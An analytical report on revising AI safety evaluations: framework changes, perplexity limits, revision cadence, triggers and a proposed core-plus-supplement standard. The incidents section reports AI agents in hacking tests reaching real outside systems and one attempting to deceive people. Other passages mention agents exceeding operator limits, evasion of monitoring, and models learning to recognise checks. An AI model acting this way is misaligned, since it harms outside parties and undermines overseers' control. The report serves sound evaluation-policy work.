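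The EU set its threshold ten times lower, at 10^25 operations, and lets the Commission change it or add other indicators without a new law. The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold. Starting in 2027, a California state department must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, but only the legislature can change them. The EU's approach seems better suited to a number that goes out of date this quickly, though it leaves companies less certain whether the rules apply to them.

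### How developers have revised their own frameworks

Since 2023, the leading developers have published frameworks that describe which abilities they consider dangerous, how they test for them, and what they will do if a model has them. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, these frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* describes a June 2026 proposal by OpenAI to put SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 into federal law. Company frameworks may therefore become even more important.

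Some of the revisions changed the tests or thresholds a good deal:

| Revision | What changed | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.0, October 2024 | A full round of tests after six months of improvements to a model instead of three | The shorter cycle favoured frequent tests over thorough ones |
| OpenAI, second version, April 2025 | Persuasion dropped as a tracked risk; four risk levels cut to two | A sharper focus on severe, measurable risks |
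| Google DeepMind, third version, September 2025 | Harmful manipulation added as a risk | New research and lessons from earlier versions |
| Anthropic, version 3.0, February 2026 | Commitment to pause removed | Ambiguous thresholds, competition and a lack of regulation |

OpenAI and Google DeepMind changed their safety frameworks in opposite directions on closely related risks within about five months. OpenAI planned to deal with persuasion through its usage rules and misuse investigations rather than through its framework. Each decision is defensible on its own, but anyone comparing how the two companies' models manipulate people can't rely on the frameworks for matching tests.

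Anthropic has revised its framework most often. The changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026. The second came about 13 months after the first, but the last five came within five months. Anthropic publishes redlines, which mark the changed wording, for most of its recent versions. It lists none for version 3.0, the largest revision, probably because so much of the text was new.

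### The end of Anthropic's pause commitment

Under the original policy, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Version 3.0 of the policy removes that promise. It separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and adds regular risk reports, external review and a published roadmap of safety goals.

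One of Anthropic's reasons was about measurement. *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap* recounts that the company found its capability thresholds "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Firstpost reports that Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

Critics were unconvinced. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider safety commitments from any laboratory worthless. Critics could also point to version 2.2 of the policy, which took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. That version narrowed the security standard that applied to the model by excluding some attacks by insiders.

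The measurement problem was real. In the same month as version 3.0, Anthropic had to fall back on a staff survey to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed one of its thresholds. But an ambiguous threshold is a reason to write a clearer one, not to stop promising to pause once a model has clearly crossed it. Only the argument about competition is a reason to drop that promise, and it would apply just as well to a perfectly specified threshold.

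Revising a threshold just as a model gets close to it is weaker evidence of bad faith than it looks. A threshold's flaws usually become apparent at that point, because nobody has had to decide a hard case before then, but that is also when the threshold starts to cost the company money. Honest and self-serving revisions therefore tend to happen at the same time, and outsiders need other evidence to tell them apart. They can ask whether the change loosened the rules and whether the company also published the result under the old rules.

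Developers also reserve the right to loosen their rules in response to competitors' actions. OpenAI's April 2025 framework lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Anthropic's current policy also has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Such clauses make it harder to predict what a threshold will require when a model reaches it.

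### Could one fixed measure replace changing tests?

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a measure that might need far less revision than a benchmark. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text.

Developers build a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection. In reinforcement learning, it practises tasks such as programming and gets rewards for good results. Perplexity measures only the first stage. If p₁, p₂, … are the probabilities that the model gave to the pieces of text that actually came next, then

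loss = −average of ln(p)

perplexity = exp(loss)

A model that always gives the correct next piece of text a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. At a probability of one quarter, the loss is 1.39 and the perplexity is 4. Lower is better for both measures. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and that OpenAI's latest models score below 0.8. Perplexity can't go below 1, so these figures must be losses, which Mowshowitz (2026) calls log-perplexity in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

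The measure needs no grader, and no model is close to predicting text perfectly, so it won't saturate soon. A developer could compare models across many years by testing them on the same collection of text. Mowshowitz thinks the measure is a good candidate for one of several. He quotes a METR employee who doubts that it is exactly the right one but prefers it to computing power, because so much progress now comes from more efficient training.

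Pachocki wanted developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until they understood their models' behaviour and could monitor it better. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, explains that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow. Here the test would stay the same and the mark would change, the reverse of the AIR-BENCH example. OpenAI didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

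Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but described three drawbacks of basing a limit on loss.

The first is that loss leaves out whatever a model gains from reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared the losses of OpenAI's models with their scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures:

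| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but let through o3, which was more capable. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

The second drawback is that developers could easily game the limit. Evaluators look for leaks and memorised answers because a company ordinarily gains from a better benchmark score, but under a limit on loss it would gain from a worse one. According to 凤凰网科技, Kaplan thinks a developer could change its training at almost no cost to raise the loss without weakening the model.

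The third is that a limit on pretraining could push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments for this stage and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

Kaplan's figures are a strong argument against a limit based on loss alone, but Pachocki had asked for other measurements too, so they disagree less than it first appears. A low loss may also be a useful warning about a model that isn't yet very capable. Kaplan himself treats loss as a rough lower bound on ability. A developer could presumably have made GPT-4.5 much stronger with more reinforcement learning, so a limit that stopped that model would have been early but still useful.

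A more basic problem is that OpenAI and Anthropic calculate loss on different text and in different units, so outsiders can compare the shapes of the two curves but not their heights. A shared limit would need a shared collection of text. An outside body would probably have to keep that text secret, much as NIST does with test data in its new evaluation programme, because public text could enter the training data.

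Kaplan would combine loss with three other measures: general capability after all training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also wants outside auditors inside the laboratories to check the numbers. This would cover more of the risk but bring back the problems perplexity was supposed to avoid. A capability index depends on which benchmarks go into it, and its makers have to add harder ones as models improve. Tests of evasion will need new tricks and monitors. Loss could still be a useful fixed series alongside measures that change.

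### Who could decide on changes?

| Who decides | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Knows the model and can act within days | Gains from an easier test |
| A government institute | Can use secret information and test every company alike | Exposed to political pressure |
| A standards body | Gives notice and takes votes | Slow, and companies often supply the experts |
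| An independent panel | Has no model to sell | Needs access and money, and someone has to choose its members |

At present, developers make most of these decisions, with some internal checks. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the first version of that framework, noted that OpenAI's board could overrule the company's leadership and that Anthropic had promised to have its board approve changes to its policy. A board can stop a careless revision, but it is a weaker safeguard against a profitable one because its members are responsible for the same company. Anthropic's policy now also has rules for selecting external reviewers and giving them access. These reviewers examine the company's risk reports, but that role doesn't give them a veto over its thresholds.

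A government institute has no product to protect, but its independence isn't guaranteed. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials at the US government's AI testing centre, formally an independent part of the Commerce Department, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. A government that wants a particular company's model in use, or out of use, could change the test instead of openly overruling its result.

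Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry body modelled on FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation for American brokers. The leading laboratories would fund it, and it would test models that they submitted voluntarily up to 30 days before release. Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, objects that this would put measurement inside the institutions being measured. Taylor helped to set up the federal testing effort in 2023 and now runs an AI company. The objection would be much weaker if companies had to pay a fee and had no say in the tests, but participation in Hassabis's scheme is voluntary, so companies could withdraw if they disliked a revision to the tests.

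It is probably best to let developers propose changes to a test, since they see problems first, and to have a body that doesn't sell models decide on any change that could turn a fail into a pass. That body needs access to the results under both the old and new versions of the test.

### A test that outsiders can't read

Only a small group can check the White House's framework for testing advanced models. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework and a classified benchmark of hacking ability, which the government uses to decide which models are "covered frontier models". The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was finished. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House wouldn't disclose the contents, who had seen them, or when companies would start using the framework.

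*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies that had read the secret rules were large ones, while developers of open-source models had largely been left out of the preview. A coalition of groups from the left and the right asked for the rules to be published. The non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September, but The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration then declined to produce key documents.

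One good reason to keep some of this secret is that a developer who knows the exact tasks can train its model on them. A list of hacking tasks might also help criminals. Taylor answers that cryptography settled the question long ago, because the algorithms that protect government systems are public, and people trust them partly for that reason. The comparison is limited because a good encryption method stays secure as long as the key is secret, even if attackers know how the method works, while a safety test relies on keeping the items themselves secret.

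The comparison does support publishing everything else. Taylor proposes a public tier of tests alongside the classified ones, starting with biodefence, child safety and ways of tracing AI-made material. Government agencies could then refuse to buy a system unless it came with evidence of what testers had checked, how, and with what margin of error. Even for the classified tests, the White House could publish the risks they cover, the rule for passing, the version number and the date of each change without revealing the tasks. If it didn't, the government could make the test easier or harder between two companies' models and outsiders couldn't tell.

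### Limiting self-serving changes

Suppose a developer uses the invented hacking standard, under which it restricts access to any model that breaks into more than 20 practice servers. A new model breaks into 24. The developer concludes that many of the servers are unrealistically easy and wants to raise the limit to 30. It may be right, but it also has a strong financial incentive to reach that conclusion.

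The simplest safeguard is to freeze the standard for each model under test. The version in force when testing starts applies to that model until the developer has made its decision, so the model with 24 break-ins is judged against the mark of 20, and the new mark applies only to later models. The freeze has to be set model by model because large developers nearly always have some model under test, and a ban on changing the standard during any test would in effect prevent it from ever changing.

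But a complete freeze would go too far. If researchers discover halfway through testing that models can now commit phone fraud, the developer should test for it at once. The freeze should therefore block changes that loosen the rules and allow those that tighten them. It isn't always clear which kind a change is. The new AIR-BENCH prompts lowered most scores but raised Llama 3.3 70B's from 0.61 to 0.64. An evaluator who isn't sure can run both versions and apply the stricter verdict. With the pass mark of 0.70, four of the 14 models would pass. This approach requires an extra run and will sometimes hold back a safe model, so it makes more sense for tests of severe dangers than for tests of rude language.

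The next safeguard is advance notice. SB 53 lets a developer explain a change up to 30 days after making it, when the model may already be on sale. If the developer had to announce the change 30 days beforehand, outside researchers could object before it took effect. Developers could still fix plainly broken test items, such as a server that no one could break into, without waiting, as long as they published the fixes with the affected scores.

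Published reasons help only if they are specific enough to check. "We have updated our thresholds to reflect what we have learned" gives readers almost no information. A useful notice for the hacking standard would list which servers were too easy, who judged them too easy, whether anyone had raised the problem before the model scored 24, and which earlier models would have passed under the new threshold. If three of those models had also exceeded 20 without causing any harm, the case for raising the threshold to 30 would be fairly good. If the new model were the only one whose verdict changed, an outside body should review the decision before the developer acts on it.

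## Should revisions follow a calendar, a trigger, or run continuously?

Whoever has the right to change a safety test also needs a rule for when to change it, which is the test's cadence. Maintainers have three basic options:

| Cadence | How it works | Best case | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rounds | Maintainers revise on dates they announce in advance | Everyone can plan, and all results from one round use the same version | A danger that appears just after a round has to wait for the next one |
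| Triggers | They revise when a specified event happens, such as an incident | The test changes only when it needs to | Nobody notices the event, or the people who notice have a reason to keep quiet |
| Continuous renewal | They replace a few items at a time, all year round | No single change is large, and leaked items soon drop out | Small changes add up, and the upkeep never ends |

### Fixed rounds

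MLPerf is a set of benchmarks that measure how fast computers train and run AI models. It doesn't test safety, but it has an unusually detailed revision calendar. In each round, chip and server makers submit results by a deadline, their competitors review them, and MLCommons, the non-profit that runs MLPerf, publishes them all on the same day.

MLCommons aims to publish results for running finished models about every six months (*MLPerf Inference*), and it has roughly kept to that schedule. Version 5.1 appeared in September 2025 (insideHPC, *MLCommons Releases MLPerf Inference v5.1 Benchmark Results*, 2025) and version 6.0 on 1 April 2026. AMD's *Posts tagged MLPerf* dates version 6.1 to 16 September. The training suite has its own rounds, and MLCommons added two benchmarks to it in June (MLCommons, 2026).

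Adding a benchmark to MLPerf is slow. Under a version of its submission rules with a sample calendar from 2022, a working group can add at most two benchmarks per round and should aim for one or none. Planning starts 28 weeks before the submission deadline. The group normally freezes its choice of model at 20 weeks, allows only bug fixes after 16, and allows no changes in the last four. If rounds are 26 weeks apart, a topic proposed just after planning starts has to wait for the next round, whose deadline is nearly 54 weeks away. The average wait would be about 41 weeks, much longer than the 26 weeks between rounds.

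The calendar makes it easy to tell which results belong to the same round. MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* require anyone quoting a result to give its version number, and allow comparisons across versions only if a public MLCommons table lists them as compatible. MLCommons also keeps a log of results it has changed or invalidated since publication, according to its *Benchmark Suite Results*. But using the same version doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* (2026) describes the version 6.0 results as only partially comparable, because Nvidia, AMD and Intel entered different systems, models and scenarios. A safety standard with fixed rounds would have to stop developers from entering only the parts on which they do best.

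### Continuous renewal

*LiveBench* tests mathematics, programming, reasoning, language, data analysis and instruction following. White, Dooley and colleagues (2024) planned to replace about a sixth of its questions each month, which would renew the whole set in about six months. They keep the newest questions private for a month and mostly replace the oldest and easiest tasks.

The rankings barely changed in the first two updates. The rank correlation from each version to the next was above 0.997, where 1 means an identical order, and average scores fell by about 1.2% in total. However, the first update added 90 questions to the original 910, and the second replaced 132 of the resulting 1,000. About 78% of the third version's questions were therefore in the original. Tests that share most of their questions will mostly agree, so these results are weak evidence of how well a ranking would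 hold if every question were replaced.

Small drops can also add up. If every monthly update lowered scores by 0.6%, a model that never changed would lose about 7% in a year. Evaluators can avoid mistaking this for a decline in the model by comparing models only within the same dated release. Epoch AI's *LiveBench* notes that each release fixes the tasks and the grading. Inspect Evals' *LiveBench*, a program for running the test, lets users choose a release by date, but warns that an update could break the code if a new kind of task needs a different scoring method.

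White and colleagues limit the monthly work to at most 50 models and about 200 questions, which still means up to about 10,000 answers. To stay within that limit, they keep only about two versions of each model family on the ranking, which leaves fewer old models for comparing releases far apart in time.

LiveCodeBench shows what happens when continuous renewal stops. It collects programming problems from online contests and records each problem's date, so evaluators can limit a test to problems newer than the model's training data. Naman Jain and colleagues wrote in *LiveCodeBench* (2024) that the benchmark would keep adding new problems. According to systems-analysis.ru's *LiveCodeBench*, the newest problems in its six releases date from March, May, July and September 2024, then January and April 2025. By 10 July 2026 there was no seventh release, and the newest problem was more than 14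 months old.

A model whose training data runs past April 2025 may have seen every problem in LiveCodeBench's sixth release. Vals AI, a company that tests models, now lists the benchmark as archived. Releases are also cumulative, so 880 of the 1,055 problems in the sixth were already in the fifth, and a score on the whole release without a date range mostly reflects old problems. The software defaults to the latest release it recognises, so the same command can run a different test after an update.

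### Triggers built into the test

AILuminate, MLCommons' safety benchmark, began with numbered releases. It launched on 4 December 2024, and version 1.1 added French on 10 February 2025. MLCommons (2025) called that version the first of several updates that year. The benchmark contains 24,000 prompts in 12 hazard categories, and MLCommons keeps the official test prompts private.

MLCommons (2026) announced in April that it would replace prompts based on their performance statistics rather than wait for "organizational bandwidth or calendar cycles". A prompt becomes a candidate for replacement if, for example, it no longer separates models, nearly every model passes it, or its results closely follow those of other prompts. MLCommons can then replace it with one from a private reserve. After each change, it recalculates the whole set's coverage of the 12 categories and range of difficulty,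 and commissions new prompts to fill any gaps.

The problem MLCommons wants to solve is widespread. It cites BenchRisk, a framework for judging benchmarks, under which 26 benchmarks had a median score of 5 out of 100 for longevity, while AILuminate scored 75. But MLCommons was still building the first parts of the new system in 2026, and it hasn't yet published evidence that scores stay comparable as prompts rotate.

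These triggers should work well for saturation and some leaks. Like any analysis of scores, though, they can't reveal a risk that the tests leave out. Rebalancing keeps the 12 existing categories in proportion, but someone outside the system has to notice when a new category is needed.

### A simple model of the interval

Some arithmetic helps with choosing an interval. Suppose that r new risks appear each year, that each one costs c for every year the test doesn't cover it, and that each revision costs K, including the work of linking old and new scores. If maintainers revise every T years, a new risk waits T/2 years on average, so

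average yearly cost = rcT/2 + K/T

The first part rises with the interval and the second falls. The total is lowest where the two effects balance, at rc/2 = K/T², which gives

T = √(2K/(rc))

Shops can use the same formula to decide how often to reorder stock. The numbers below are invented, and the unit of cost is arbitrary.

| Case | r | c | K | Best interval | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
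| Starting point | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 year | 4 |
| Four times as many new risks | 16 | 1 | 2 | 6 months | 8 |
| A fast supplement covers three quarters of new risks | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 years | 2, plus the supplement |

The best interval depends on a square root, so four times as many risks only halve it. The total loss also changes fairly little near the best interval. In the first case, revising every six months or every two years would raise it from 4 to 5 a year. Nobody has a precise estimate of r, but maintainers therefore don't need one.

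Preparation time can matter more than the choice of interval. If each revision takes L years to prepare and can cover only the risks in its plan from the start, every new risk waits L years longer. This adds rcL to the yearly loss, whatever the interval. With MLPerf's 28 weeks of preparation, that is about 2.2 a year in the first case. Halving the preparation time would reduce the yearly loss by about 1.1, slightly more than maintainers would add by choosing an interval twice as long as the best one.

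The supplement in the third case saves 2 a year on the core, but delays and updates offset some of that saving. If its maintainers update it every three months, the three risks it handles each year will wait an average of six weeks each, which reduces the saving by about 0.4. That leaves about 1.6 for four updates, or 0.4 each. So the supplement is worth having only if the burden of one update is less than about a fifth of that of a full revision.

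The model leaves out several things:

- **Rare catastrophes.** Suppose that once a decade a risk appears that costs 100 a year while uncovered. It adds 10 to the 4 that ordinary risks contribute to rc, and the best interval falls from a year to about six months. One rare danger then outweighs all the common ones, but its cost and frequency are guesses. An emergency procedure is a better answer than revising everything on a schedule based on a guess.
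- **Gaming.** If a developer knows that a harder version arrives in January, it can test and release its model in December.
- **Undetected risks.** The formula assumes that people know about a risk when the next revision comes. If nobody has noticed it, even a monthly revision won't include it.
- **Accumulating error.** Each revision adds uncertainty to the long-run series. If every link has an independent standard error of two points, four yearly revisions produce an error of four points, and eight half-yearly ones produce 5.7.

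### Four usable triggers

A trigger such as "when the test is out of date" is too vague to use, because people will disagree about when that is. Each trigger's definition should state what event activates it, what happens next and who can act. The thresholds below are suggestions.

| Trigger | Threshold | What follows | Who can pull it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturation | The five best models are within the margin of error of each other and above 90% of the highest achievable score | Harder items | The test's operator, automatically |
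| Serious incident | Harm or a near-miss involves a danger that the test leaves out | An emergency addition | Anyone can report it; a body that sells no models decides |
| Jump in capability | A model finishes tasks twice as long as the trend predicted | Harder items and a search for missing risks | Any evaluator who has measured the jump |
| Learning after release | Results on a fixed sample of items move by more than five points | A new run of the existing test | The developer or an outside auditor |

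Saturation is the easiest trigger to measure and probably the most common. Stanford's 2026 AI Index warned that "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months" (quoted in Axios, *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, 2026). Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers and governments, released a harder benchmark of hacking ability in late June.

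The last trigger is for models that keep learning after release, which aren't yet in wide use. Oxford AIGI's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) explains that developers currently fix a model's weights before release, so the model people use is the one that evaluators tested. A model that kept learning from its users could drift from the behavior evaluators saw. For example, if users often object to refusals and turn out to have good reasons, the model might learn to give in to anyone who objects. Oxford AIGI suggests limiting how far a model may drift before it needs retesting, and stating how long each evaluation remains valid.

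Here the model has changed rather than the test, so evaluators should rerun the old version before revising anything. Suppose they check a model every week with 400 requests, 90% of which it refused at release. The difference between two such runs has a standard error of about 2.1 points. A drop of more than five points would happen by chance in slightly under 1% of checks, or about once every two years. But if the model learns from the weekly checks, it may learn to recognise them, so evaluators would need fresh requests or a way to keep the checks out of its training.

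### The 2026 testing incidents

In the summer of 2026, several organisations disclosed that AI models had reached real outside systems during tests of their hacking ability. Taylor links to dated reports on OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. On 4 August, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed a case of its own, in which an agent also tried to deceive real people (Alspach, 2026, *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing*). The first official changes to testing practice followed in the autumn.

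| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 July | Reuters reports that an OpenAI agent compromised an account at a second company, after the breach of Hugging Face |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses that its models accessed three companies' systems |
| 4 August | AISI discloses its own incident |
| 5 August | Reuters covers a report of a similar incident at Meta |
| 18 August | Reuters reports that OpenAI is slowing model training to improve security |
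| 1 October | AISI announces new controls and resumes most testing |
| Mid-October | Three US agencies publish guidance on such incidents |
| 12 November | Australia publishes guidance on securing test environments |

AISI had paused its riskiest hacking evaluations. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring evaluations in real time, and reassessed how it designs them. These changes took about eight weeks from AISI's disclosure. The US guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), came out about eleven weeks after Anthropic's disclosure, and the Australian government's *Securing AI testing environments* came out fifteen weeks after it.

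An incident can therefore lead to new official guidance within a few months. But these were changes to one institute's practice and voluntary advice, which are much easier to issue than a revision of a test that many organisations share. Not every development that summer was a response to an incident. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the White House's framework as arriving weeks after the breaches, but an executive order had already called for it in June.

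The changes mainly concern how to run a test safely, not which dangers it covers, but they can still affect scores. AISI had given its agents internet access because real attackers have it, and Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* warns that some tests become less realistic without it. The same model might break into fewer of the same practice servers under the new controls. Evaluators should treat the controls as a new version of the protocol and run several models under both the old and new conditions in a sealed copy of the environment.

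The incidents also help in deciding who should be able to trigger a revision. According to Taylor, Hugging Face noticed and stopped the break-in five days before OpenAI realised that one of its own tests had caused it. A rule that let only the developer start a revision would have delayed it by at least five days. The US guidance recommends that organisations set up channels to receive reports from affected outsiders.

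NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise the limits set by its operator. A near-miss is an event that presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident. A safety standard could use both definitions to trigger revisions, but a standard that covers misuse would need another definition as well. The agencies treat actions that result from an attacker's hidden instructions as instructed, so those don't count as control incidents. A case in which a criminal tells a model to rob a bank wouldn't count either.

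The agencies also leave common severity scores for future work and ask each organisation to set its own criteria. Until there is a shared scale, one laboratory may report an event as serious that another would file as a near-miss. AISI seems to expect this kind of gradual development. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that progress has outpaced several safety practices and that AISI wants to help establish best practice that could later inform formal standards.

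### A stable core with a fast supplement

Different parts of a standard need different revision schedules, much as the list of flaws and the severity formula in the CVE system change at different speeds. A standard can combine these schedules by having a stable core and a fast supplement. The core changes on a calendar, with a few items rotated in between, and the supplement changes when a trigger occurs. The example below shows how this could work for the invented hacking standard with 100 practice servers, using numbers that are starting points and don't come from any existing standard.

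| Rule | Core | Supplement |
|---|---|---|
| Contents | 100 practice servers | One short test for each new risk |
| Version number | 2.0 for a new edition, 2.1 for a rotation of items | Year and quarter, such as 2027-Q3 |
| Normal revision | Every two years | Every three months |
| Result | One score out of 100 | A separate result for each risk, never a total |
| Shared items | 40 servers carry over to the next edition | None |
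| Private items | All of them; 15 rotate every six months | All of them |
| Overlap period | Three months, with at least twelve models run on both editions | One quarter, if the test for a risk changes |
| Emergency route | Only to withdraw a broken or leaked server | New risk listed within 72 hours, provisional test within 14 days |
| Expiry | 27 months after publication, when the overlap ends | 12 months after the first test, renewable once |

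To prepare for rotation, the operator builds 160 servers before publishing edition 2.0 and tests them all on at least twelve models to measure their difficulty. It puts 40 in the shared set, 60 in the rotating set and 60 in reserve. Every six months it replaces 15 of the rotating servers with reserves of similar measured difficulty. Three rotations in two years use 45 reserves, which leaves 15 to replace any servers that leak or break. At least 40 servers stay the same throughout, or 55 if the operator never replaces the same position twice. If a decision depends on a small difference between versions 2.0 and 2.3, evaluators can check that difference on the unchanged servers.

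Candidate risks for the supplement come from incident reports, open-ended probing and experts' accounts of how an attack might work. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, recommends updating such accounts regularly to include new kinds of attack. Not every candidate needs a test; the operator can list a risk as untested, which takes days and warns readers not to assume that the standard covers it.

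The design also needs rules for retirement, because "every model passes" can mean different things:

- If a server leaks or turns out to be broken, the operator withdraws it at once and recalculates the affected scores.
- If nearly every leading model can break into a server, the operator replaces it with a harder one and records that the ability is now common. The danger hasn't gone away just because the item no longer separates models.
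- If every model refuses a harmful request, a small sample of such requests stays in use, since a later model could do worse.
- A risk leaves the standard only when something in the world has changed, for example when nearly everyone has installed a fix.

### One new risk from report to retirement

Suppose that edition 2.0 comes out on 1 January 2027 and covers only break-ins. The rest of this example is invented too.

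1. On 15 March 2027, a bank reports that criminals are using an AI model to phone customers and talk them into transferring money.
2. On 18 March, the operator adds "phone fraud: not yet tested" to the supplement. Every new report that uses the standard must include that line.
3. On 29 March, the operator publishes a provisional test of 20 staged calls to volunteers. The leading model persuades nine of them. The result of 45% has a standard error of 11 points, so it is good evidence of a danger but too rough to rank similar models.
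4. In July, the 2027-Q3 update replaces this with a test of 60 calls. Evaluators run both versions on the same models for one quarter. The leading model persuades 30 of the 60 volunteers, with a standard error of about 6.5 points.
5. At the end of March 2028, the test is due to expire. Banks are still reporting cases, so the operator renews it for a year.
6. On 1 January 2029, edition 3.0 of the core adds phone fraud as a separate score. The 40 shared servers still connect the break-in scores to edition 2.0.
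7. At the end of March 2029, the overlap period ends and the supplement's test expires.

The leading model's break-in score stays the same throughout because it doesn't include phone fraud. The public gets its first warning after three days and its first measurement after two weeks, instead of waiting 21 months for the next edition.

Expiry dates keep the supplement from growing without limit. If it gains three tests a year and none can last more than two years, it never holds more than about six. Expiry dates also force the operator to decide what to do with each test. Without the deadline in step 5, an old fraud test could stay in place for years because nobody had time to review it.

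### Cost, secrecy and false assurance

Small evaluators could struggle to run all these tests. The core takes 300 attempts per model, at three per server, and six supplement tests of 60 calls each would add 360, more than doubling the work. A university group or small company could run the core and only the supplement tests that matter for its purpose, as long as it lists the ones it skipped. A developer of a leading model should have to run them all.

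The operator would link the editions once for everyone. Two editions with 40 shared servers contain 160 different servers in total, so three attempts on each by twelve models come to 5,760 attempts. Running these every two years would be expensive. If the money runs out, the standard could end up like LiveCodeBench, with a sound design but no new items. The operator should secure funding for at least one full edition before it publishes the first.

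Private items create a different problem, because outsiders can't check them. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro were broken after examining tasks that anyone could read. Similar faults in a private test could go unnoticed for years. MLCommons keeps its prompts private but publishes its methods, the criteria for choosing prompts and the rules for retiring them. This would help outsiders spot flaws in the procedure, but they still couldn't check the prompts themselves.

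The operator can also publish retired servers. The operator first publishes each server's digital fingerprint, a short code computed from its files that changes if the files change, on the day the server enters the test. When the server retires, anyone can examine it and confirm that it is the one evaluators used. If the operator chooses the 15 servers for each rotation at random and reviewers find no faults in the first batch, up to about 18% of the rotating servers could still be faulty (at 95% confidence). After 45 servers without a fault, that upper limit falls to about 6%. The 40 shared servers must stay secret longer, so independent auditors would need to examine them under a confidentiality agreement.

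Secrecy also depends on the companies being tested, because they can see the test items when evaluators reach a model through their servers. MLCommons has agreements with AI companies that let it send thousands of harmful prompts without setting off their abuse detection. For a private core, such agreements should also forbid the company to train on the items or show them to its developers.

False assurance is harder to prevent. A core score that stays steady for two years looks authoritative, and readers may mistake it for a measure of overall safety. For example, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), several leading models earned "Good" or "Very Good" ratings on AILuminate under standard use, but every model tested did worse when the prompts included jailbreak attempts. Someone who saw only the standard-use ratings would have too much confidence in the models.

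The operator can require anyone who quotes the core score to print the edition, the supplement results and the list of untested risks beside it. MLCommons enforces its rules through the MLPerf trademark. It gives violators three business days to take down a misleading claim and can ban them from submitting results. A newspaper may still print only the core score, so the score's name should describe what it measures. "Server break-in score" is much harder to mistake for a general verdict than "core safety score".
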